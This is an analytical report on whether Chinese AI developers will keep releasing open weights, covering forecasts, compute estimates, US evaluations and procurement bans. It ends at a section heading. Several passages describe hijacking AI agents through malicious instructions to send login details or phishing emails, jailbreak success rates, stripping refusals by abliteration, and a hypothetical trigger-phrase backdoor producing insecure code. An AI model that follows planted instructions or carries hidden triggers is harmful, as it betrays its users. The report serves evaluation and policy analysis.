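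By April 2026 Lambert was more worried about money. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argued that fewer and fewer companies would publish near-frontier models as training costs rose, and that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they kept their strategy. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he thought Chinese laboratories might struggle to raise money as soon as late 2026, with the effects showing in their models three to nine months later. So far investors have been willing to fund them, giving Moonshot more than $2 billion in May alone. Moonshot and Z.ai have since run into delays, but the people who described the delays to Reuters blamed chips and barriers to distillation, not a lack of money. Lambert's longer-term argument may still prove right.

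In July, Lambert and Brand reviewed their earlier forecasts in *Open models recap*. Lambert had expected rising training costs to widen the gap between open and closed models, but he conceded that it seemed to be shrinking. His forecast may only have been early, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could grow from between three and six months to about nine. For the rest of 2026, Lambert and Brand expected a MiniMax model with more than a trillion parameters and perhaps a big release from Tencent. Tencent has launched Hy4 and promised to release its weights, but MiniMax's large model has apparently not appeared.

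ChinaTalk predicted in April that the need for money would lead the whole industry to stop releasing weights. This has happened with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max but not with the flagship models of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI firms scaled open source models* (2026), also from April, predicted only that thin profit margins would lead firms to combine open and closed models.

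In late July, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist* published *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, which also expects a mixture. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks openness is too politically useful for the Communist Party to give up. But it also cites the chair's statement at the World AI Conference, which asked governments to respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. That would leave a struggling company free to close its models. The article also reports that technicians at Moonshot said in May that their research team preferred open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. If so, Moonshot could change its policy because the marketing team prevailed, even without new pressure from rivals or the government.

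*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026) predicts that Chinese firms will stay open for now, but that they may have stronger reasons to protect their weights if they catch up with American firms or overtake them. The second prediction is untested because no Chinese firm has caught up.

Predictions that the state would step in have been the least accurate. Webster notes that observers have expected this since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. He compares these observers to the American political scientists who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. But the failed predictions are weaker evidence that a ban is unlikely than they seem, because even if the chance of a ban were 20% a year, there would be a 64% chance of two years passing without one. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*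 (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who suggested in July 2026 that China might come to find the strongest models too dangerous to release. Five months without a ban are only weak evidence against his view.

### Why the exact question matters

Forecasters who seem to disagree are often answering different questions. Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31* reproduces the rules of a market on the timing of DeepSeek's release. The rules required public access to the model, but an open beta was enough, so DeepSeek could apparently have met the condition without publishing any weights. The market's price therefore did not measure expectations about openness. The Manifold market on Ball's prediction was a much better measure because it named the firm, specified its best model and set a three-month deadline for the weights. By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open despite its 12-day delay.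 Qwen4-Max will count as closed if Alibaba has not published the weights by mid-February 2027.

The wording of a forecast can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose five Chinese firms each have a 60% chance of publishing the weights of their next flagship, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all five publish is 0.6^5, or about 8%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report 8% and 99%, depending on which outcome they were forecasting, and seem to disagree sharply about whether China will stay open.

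If there is also a 20% chance that the state blocks every release, all the figures fall by a fifth, so the chance of at least one release drops to 79% and the chance of five to 6%. Having five firms protects well against one of them changing its mind, but a government order would stop them all. In this example, such an order accounts for nearly all the remaining risk that nobody publishes.

A government order is the most extreme cause that the firms share, but a shortage of chips, a fall in AI shares or a serious hacking incident would also affect several of them at once. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each firm has a 90% chance of publishing in a good year and a 30% chance in a bad one. Each firm's overall chance is still 60%, but because the firms share the same good and bad years, it is more likely that all of them publish, or that none do, than if their decisions were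 independent.

| Question, with invented figures | Independent firms | Independent firms, 20% chance of a state block | Good and bad years, no state block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one particular firm publish its flagship? | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Will at least one of the five? | 99% | 79% | 92% |
| Will all five? | 8% | 6% | 30% |

Shared causes also affect how much we can learn from a single closure. If the firms were independent, one firm's decision to withhold its weights would leave each other firm's chance of releasing at 60%. If they share good and bad years, the same decision makes a bad year 87.5% likely and lowers each other firm's chance to about 38%. How much we can infer also depends on the reason for the closure. If Moonshot closed its flagship because it could no longer rent chips, we should expect other firms that rent chips to be under the same pressure. We can infer much less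 about Alibaba's rivals from its closure of Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba usually closes its largest models.

Some influences push firms in opposite directions. For example, when one firm stops releasing weights, those that still release them may attract its users. Such influences make it less likely that all five firms close at once or that all five stay open. One firm's launch may also encourage another to release weights, as Kimi K3's launch may have encouraged Alibaba to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

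### Meta's change of course

The closest precedent for a leading open developer closing its flagship is the American company Meta. It began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and for a time they were the best-known open models. In April 2026 it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Lambert cites this shift as an early example of what he expects to happen more often as the cost of keeping up with the frontier rises.

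Meta still supports open weights in public and releases some, even though it has closed its best model. In August 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* listed Meta among the American firms that still provide open models, though these trail the Chinese ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, Meta also joined Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies in an open letter warning the US government against "premature restrictions" on such models. We should therefore be careful about treating Chinese executives' praise for open source as a sign that their companies will keep releasing their best models.

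Meta's precedent applies best to China's large platform companies. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it did not need to sell access to its models and lost few sales by publishing Llama, but it still closed its flagship model. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance don't depend on selling models either, and Alibaba's current policy already looks much like Meta's.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a different position from Meta, which has enough chips to offer its models to billions of people through its own apps and doesn't need a free release to get noticed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American that publishing a strong model lets a smaller company such as Moonshot gain influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Meta's decision is therefore weak evidence about what these three will do, though it shows that a long record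 of open releases can end with a single new model.

Firms can also start releasing weights after withholding them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some flagships. Baidu later kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. A firm that closes one flagship may well open the next, as Alibaba did in August 2026.

### Whether competition keeps developers open

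Many people expect Chinese models to stay open because free models put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) offers some support. In early August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was only one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, but V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

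But firms have closed their models even when rivals' models were free. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model 12 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. ByteDance, MiniMax and Meta have kept important models closed while good alternatives were available to download. Low prices hurt start-ups more than platform companies, so the competition argument is a reason to expect start-ups to close their models later, but it doesn't prove that they never will.

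The investor's estimate also shows what a leader could gain by no longer releasing its weights. The remaining 5% of requests would be the hardest, for which customers pay most. Anthropic's Fable costs about 57 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4. If the hardest 5% of requests sold at Fable's price and the rest at DeepSeek's, and all used the same number of output tokens, the 5% would earn about three times as much as the other 95%.

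A Chinese firm with a clear lead could compete for that business, but would lose much of it to hosts if it published the weights. Forecasters have thought such a lead unlikely. In April 2025, Manifold's *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world* gave DeepSeek an 11% chance of leading by a wide margin on 1 February 2026, which did not happen. ClearMarket's *Will a Chinese AI model be ranked #1 by June 30, 2025?*, which covered June 2026 despite its title, showed a 1.8% chance early that month. No Chinese model seems to have taken first place by the deadline, and Alibaba claimed only fifth for its best model in August. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with several American developers in between.

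Topping a ranking might not be enough to make a Chinese developer stop releasing weights. State of AI, which predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard, notes that when models are separated by a fraction of a point, their order depends largely on who released last. A developer would gain little by closing its model over a lead that a rival could erase within weeks. To have a reason to close it, the developer would need a lead that lasted through its rivals' next releases.

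A Chinese firm could pull well ahead of the other open developers without catching the Americans. American chip controls might help it do so, because they affect Chinese firms unequally. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

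Suppose DeepSeek released a strong new flagship early in 2027 while Moonshot's Kimi K4 was delayed until mid-year. For some months, DeepSeek might have no open-weight rival of similar strength. It would still compete with closed American models abroad, but much less directly in China. Whether it published its weights would then depend mainly on Liang Wenfeng's convictions and his wish to keep his staff. If it withheld them, people could still download the second-best Chinese models, but these would be further from the frontier.

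### Warning signs, in order of importance

This list puts first the signs that should most change an estimate of whether the best Chinese models will stay downloadable.

1. A closed flagship from a firm that had always published its own. Webster put this first among the signs to watch in his July newsletter, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. One such closure would show that a firm had changed its policy, and two within a few months would suggest a shared cause. The sign can mislead if the closed model is not really the flagship, as with Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, or if the firm is unusual, as Alibaba proved to be in the spring. As of early December, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had not closed a flagship. Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November, and it is unclear whether the public can download it.

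2. Refused or slow export licences. A refusal would matter more than any company's decision, because officials could apply the same reasoning to every large model. Under the draft, open releases should get permission almost at once, so a wait of more than six weeks, the limit for ordinary applications, would mean that the promised fast procedure was not working. The first applications might take longer simply because the procedure was new, and a firm that wanted to close its model anyway could blame the licence. Officials could also act without refusing anything. Webster suggests looking for signs that developers have built government-required limits into their models. Moonshot and Tencent have limited their models' hacking skills, but both present this as their own choice. No licence can be late yet, because the draft is not in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded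 Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 may be among the first real tests. GLM-5.4 will not test the size rule, because it has only about 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times.

3. A DeepSeek flagship that goes on sale without any word about its weights. DeepSeek has published recent models on the day it launched them, so even a week's silence would be unusual. It would also suggest that Liang's personal commitment, the strongest in the industry, had given way to something else. Silence before a launch means very little. V4.1 Pro had apparently not appeared in any form by early December, but a developer can be late because it lacks chips or because American firms have made distillation harder. Chan told VOA that barriers to distillation would be felt sooner, in updates to existing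 models, while limits on renting chips would mostly hold back the long training runs behind new flagships.

4. Longer delays between selling a model and publishing it. Lambert and Brand recall that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours or days of finishing a model, or a week at most. The wait for the main flagships since July has been between nine days and two weeks, and it did not grow from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. A longer wait would suggest that the developer wanted more time as the only seller. But it could also be testing the model for dangerous abilities or giving hosts time to prepare, since the largest models are hard to run. A delay of three months, or a launch with no date for the weights, would be much more worrying than another week.

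5. Narrower licences. These show that a developer wants a larger share of what others earn from its model. Moonshot has gone furthest in this direction with its licence for Kimi K3. The sign is ambiguous because payments from hosts may be what allows a developer to keep publishing. Users may also ignore the terms. 凤凰网 reports that Cursor was earning about $167 million a month when it launched Composer 2, eight times the level at which K2.5's licence required a product to display the model's name, but its interface did not mention Kimi. Nor are all licences getting narrower. DeepSeek still uses the MIT licence, and Tencent, which used to bar users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea, has released a recent model under Apache 2.0. A licence that banned all commercial hosting would be a much stronger warning than a new revenue threshold.

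6. Thinner technical reports. A developer that stops explaining how it trained its models may have decided that its methods are too valuable to share, and its weights could be next. In March 2026 Luong found that most leading Chinese laboratories published details of their models, and nobody seems to have measured whether they have become more secretive since. This is the weakest sign because firms make the two decisions separately. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) names ByteDance among the organisations with the most popular research papers on its site, although ByteDance has never published its leading models. A firm could equally publish its weights with hardly any explanation.

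The best evidence that openness will continue would be for Moonshot or Z.ai to publish the weights of a model with more than 2 trillion parameters soon after the Chinese export rules take effect. That would show that the firm still wanted to release its flagship and that the government was willing to let it. If DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1 Pro on launch day while its rivals' flagships were still delayed, it would show that at least one firm stays open when it has little competition from other open models.

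## What outsiders learn from downloadable Chinese models

Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can count its weights, estimate how much computing went into training it, test it without the developer's filters and train it further. An API user usually can't do all of this and has to trust that the developer hasn't changed the model.

### Size and design

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot left many details for a later technical report when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. At the end of the month, Moonshot released the weights with a fuller description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It lists 93 layers and 896 "experts", blocks of weights that the model switches on as needed. The model uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always on, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. Anyone can check these numbers against the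 downloaded files, whereas outsiders can't verify Qwen4-Max's reported size of 2.4 trillion weights.

The design also shows what a model costs to run. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models handle long texts, uses K3's published configuration to calculate how much memory the model needs to keep track of a million tokens. Only 24 of the layers keep a record that grows with the text, and each stores 512 two-byte numbers per token. The total is 24 × 512 × 2 × 1,000,000 bytes, or about 24.6 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, needs about 13 times as much for the same length of text. Analysts can use such figures to judge how many customers Moonshot could serve with a given number of chips.

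Configuration files can also reveal where a model came from. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government money. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

### Estimating training compute

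The earlier rule of thumb was six operations per active weight for each training token. Two of them process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. As a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7×10^24 FLOP. That is roughly half of Epoch AI's figure for the largest Chinese training runs and a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit operations could do this much computation in about four weeks.

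An analyst can count a model's active weights from the files but has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. Without that number for K3, the last row of the table is based only on the assumption that Moonshot trained it on between 15.5 trillion tokens, which *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for that earlier model, and the 33 trillion used for V4 Pro.

| Model | Active weights | Pre-training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
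|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Assumed: 15.5 to 33 trillion | 1.0 to 2.1×10^25 |

The largest error is probably that the rule leaves out all training after pre-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It then trained one model to imitate the specialists. In reinforcement learning, generating each token takes about two operations per active weight, and learning from it takes about six. If DeepSeek had used 5 trillion tokens (an invented figure) this way, it would have added about 2×10^24 FLOP, or a fifth of the pre-training total.

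The omission matters more for some models. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", yet the rule gives both models the same figure. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* hints at how much practice K3 had. It says Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, or isolated practice environments, while training and testing the model. But nobody can convert that count into FLOP without knowing how many tokens the model produced in each sandbox.

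The rule also leaves out much of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and any experiments or runs that the developer abandoned. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek probably had a failed training run that delayed V4 by months. That run would add to what the model cost DeepSeek, but the finished weights contain no trace of it. The estimate is good enough to tell a run of 10^25 FLOP from one of 10^26, which is the kind of distinction export rules usually require, but it can't reliably separate two models whose training compute differs by 30%.

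### CAISI's evaluations

The most detailed official tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, the American testing centre. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

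The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task and make it, for example, send out login details. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents using leading American models. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

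Because V4 Pro's weights were downloadable, CAISI (2026) could run the model itself on cloud servers when evaluating it in April 2026. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. One of them, PortBench, is a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. If CAISI had sent the PortBench tasks to DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek could have kept them and trained later models on them.

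V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure different skills, but the larger gap on PortBench is consistent with Epoch AI's suggestion that developers of open models tune them to public tests.

CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

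*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. That lag is longer than most of the estimates for open models discussed above. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old, although the text of its report says the model trails the frontier by three to six months on reasoning.

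CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is a reason for caution about its results. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that the gap between the two countries is widening in CAISI's results but roughly constant in the independent Artificial Analysis index. But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reported that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. In 2025 it had found that DeepSeek cost more. Critics can also download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, though not PortBench.

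The July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 focused more on safeguards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of using Z.ai's API because results there might differ, especially on security. This let it measure how the model behaves for someone who runs it privately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

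CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none ever worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had also described the model's coding ability as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI could have gone further by editing the weights to remove the model's refusals, a technique called abliteration, but it did not test a version altered this way. Its figures are therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2.

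### Political censorship

A Chinese chatbot may avoid a political subject because its developer trained the model to avoid it, or because a filter on the developer's servers blocks the answer. An API user often can't tell which. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware bypasses that filter, so any avoidance that remains comes from the model.

CAISI measures censorship by asking political questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points appear in the answers. For DeepSeek V3.1 the figures were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. The model's answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English and hardly any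 in Spanish or Arabic, so a foreign tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

### Further training and repeatable tests

Outsiders need a model's weights to measure how much more capable it becomes with further training. A month after Moonshot published K3, the American company Applied Compute described training it further as a coding agent. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that the company had to redesign parts of its systems because the model was so large. Few academic groups could do the same, but a government institute with enough chips could find out how much more dangerous a model becomes with training. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that the increase in danger could be alarming.

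Downloaded weights also stay the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of whether AI models can stand in for survey respondents, notes that researchers can rerun an open model indefinitely, while a hosted one may drift. For example, DeepSeek switched from V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash in September, so anyone who later tried to repeat CAISI's April tests through the API would probably have tested a different model. They could still use the downloaded weights to test the model CAISI tested.

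Outsiders can also use a fixed model to find differences between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in CAISI's joint tests with AISI later that month. If the weights were the same, the difference came from chance or from how the testers ran the benchmark.

### What the weights leave hidden

A developer's published model may not be its best. Moonshot withheld the version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking, and any developer may have a stronger model in training. Tests of published weights therefore give a lower limit on what a Chinese company can do.

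Developers usually keep their training data secret too. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that Moonshot released some of its training software and explained how it collected its data, but did not release the data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the data included benchmark questions or how much of the text was generated by other companies' models.

Having the weights doesn't guarantee that testers will find every harmful behaviour either. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the input contained a particular phrase, and testers who never used the phrase would see nothing unusual. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Open weights do make discovery more likely, because they let many people look for such behaviour for as long as they like.

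### The distillation dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3, and threatened an investigation and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

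Moonshot published K3's weights at about the same time, but they could not settle whether K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Such training changes a model's weights through the same process as training on human writing. If an analyst found that K3 shares unusual mistakes with Claude, or phrases Claude often uses, that would be suggestive, but K3 might have learned them from the many AI-written pages on the internet.

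Moonshot uses a form of distillation that nobody objects to. According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot's technical report describes training nine teacher models in-house and combining their abilities in K3. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whose answers the teachers learned from.

K3's test results are also ambiguous. It was much weaker than the best American models at building cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about tasks that model refused. But a company that had put little effort into teaching its model to hack would get the same result without distillation.

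The ministry's arguments are no more conclusive. It cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation, presumably because copying takes time. But copying could also shorten the interval by making it easier to catch up. The ministry's claim about American companies, even if true, has no bearing on what Moonshot did.

The best evidence would be American companies' records of who sent them requests and how many, and Moonshot's records of its training data. Neither government has published such evidence in its statements on K3. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, but part of its report is classified, so outsiders can't fully judge the basis for its conclusions.

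### If the flagships closed

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models but still sold access to them, outsiders could still measure most of what the models do for ordinary customers. Epoch AI scored Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had no public weights, on the same index as open models. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier might be only slightly less certain.

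Testing for dangerous abilities would suffer more. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, it used versions of those models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese company would be much less likely to provide such a version to an American agency. Testers would see only what got through the filters, and the company could detect them, block them or learn from their questions. They also could not measure what further training would add to the model's abilities.

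Outsiders would largely have to guess a model's size. Larger models cost more to run, so price is a clue, but a poor one. CAISI listed V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens in May, and by the summer Fortune reported $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. An analyst who assumed price was proportional to active weights could have been wrong by a factor of four.

Chip purchases would give a rough ceiling on training compute. Suppose a developer owned 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* equates that number with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for full-precision work. Over three months, 5,000 B200s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed could perform about 3.5×10^25 operations. If the developer used half of them for one month and kept the rest for customers, the total would be about 6×10^24. These estimates differ by a factor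 of six even though they assume the same number of chips, and outsiders don't know that number for most Chinese developers. For K3, knowing the number of active weights narrowed the range to a factor of two.

If Chinese developers closed their models, company accounts would still help outsiders study the publicly listed ones. Epoch AI has compared MiniMax's and Z.ai's reported spending on computing with the cost of training the models they released soon afterwards. But it based most of those training costs on its own estimates of each model's training FLOP, which would be less certain for closed models.

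Developers could keep publishing new methods in research papers without disclosing which ones their flagship models use. Job advertisements show which chips and skills a company wants, and reporters can find out about departures and delays, as ChinaTalk did with V4. These sources are more useful for learning a company's direction than for measuring its latest model.

Outsiders would be most uncertain if a developer neither published nor sold its best model and kept it to speed up its own research, because they could not test it. Moonshot's major releases have been about six months apart, so an estimate of a hidden model's ability could easily be wrong by a generation. Intelligence agencies might learn more from intercepted messages or people inside the company, but outside researchers could not check the agencies' claims by testing the model.

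## Western policy if the strongest Chinese models stay downloadable

If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, anyone with enough hardware, including criminals, will have AI only months behind the frontier. American developers will also face rivals that charge much less. These problems need different policies. For example, banning Chinese models from American offices might help OpenAI's sales, but it would not stop a hacker from downloading one.

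The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China say in their joint November report that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Thorbecke counters that misusing an enormous model still takes immense computing resources. That should hold back amateurs, but attackers can rent computers, and GLM-5.3 is only about a ninth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

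*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most, but its figures also exclude companies' use of downloaded models on their own machines.

### Bans and procurement limits

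In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had, and it published the order in October. It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, a council of agencies recommends excluding a supplier, which then has 30 days to respond and can later appeal to a federal court, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains.

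The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. Contractors must check their government work, including subcontractors' work, for these products and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued parallel but narrower orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

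Some members of Congress want to go further. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, has proposed banning all models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two more proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two representatives on 1 October, would also stop agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, or any substantially derived from those models. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

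The House report recommends similar bans for federal contractors. It also recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

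These limits can protect the organisations that obey them, but not the victims of attackers who use the same models. How much protection they give depends on the risk. DHS's main complaint was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government can demand it. An agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own servers would send DeepSeek no data. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the other privacy concerns apply to American models too.

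A better argument for the limits is that the model itself may be insecure. In CAISI's 2025 tests, malicious instructions got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, compared with none for GPT-5, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later resisted every hijacking method CAISI tried, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. Requiring every model to pass the same security test would be fairer and also catch insecure American models.

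The chairmen answer that ordinary tests may miss some problems. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect. He is right that the possibility of hidden faults doesn't justify a general ban. But a few functions, such as controlling a power grid, are sensitive enough to justify excluding a supplier on suspicion alone, and the operator can usually afford an alternative.

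A ban on all American use would be much harder to defend. The Commerce Department's power to block transactions with adversary countries rests on an emergency law that exempts "information or informational materials". Courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. It is unsettled whether model weights would qualify. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since users can rename a model or build it into another product.

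Officials have looked for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Supporters think disclosure would reduce reliance on the models. It might, but without making anyone safer, because a label doesn't show whether a company has secured the model. Companies still need to know which models they run. Even the government has erred here, using an Alibaba model on one of its websites to search proposed regulations.

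The remaining option is to offer companies a better alternative to Chinese models. A bill that was advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report also recommends building an American alternative, which Uren considers its best idea. The start-up Reflection AI released one candidate, Beam, in October. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. American open models could also help attackers, but they add little to the danger as long as they are no more capable than the Chinese models already available.

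### Sanctions on developers

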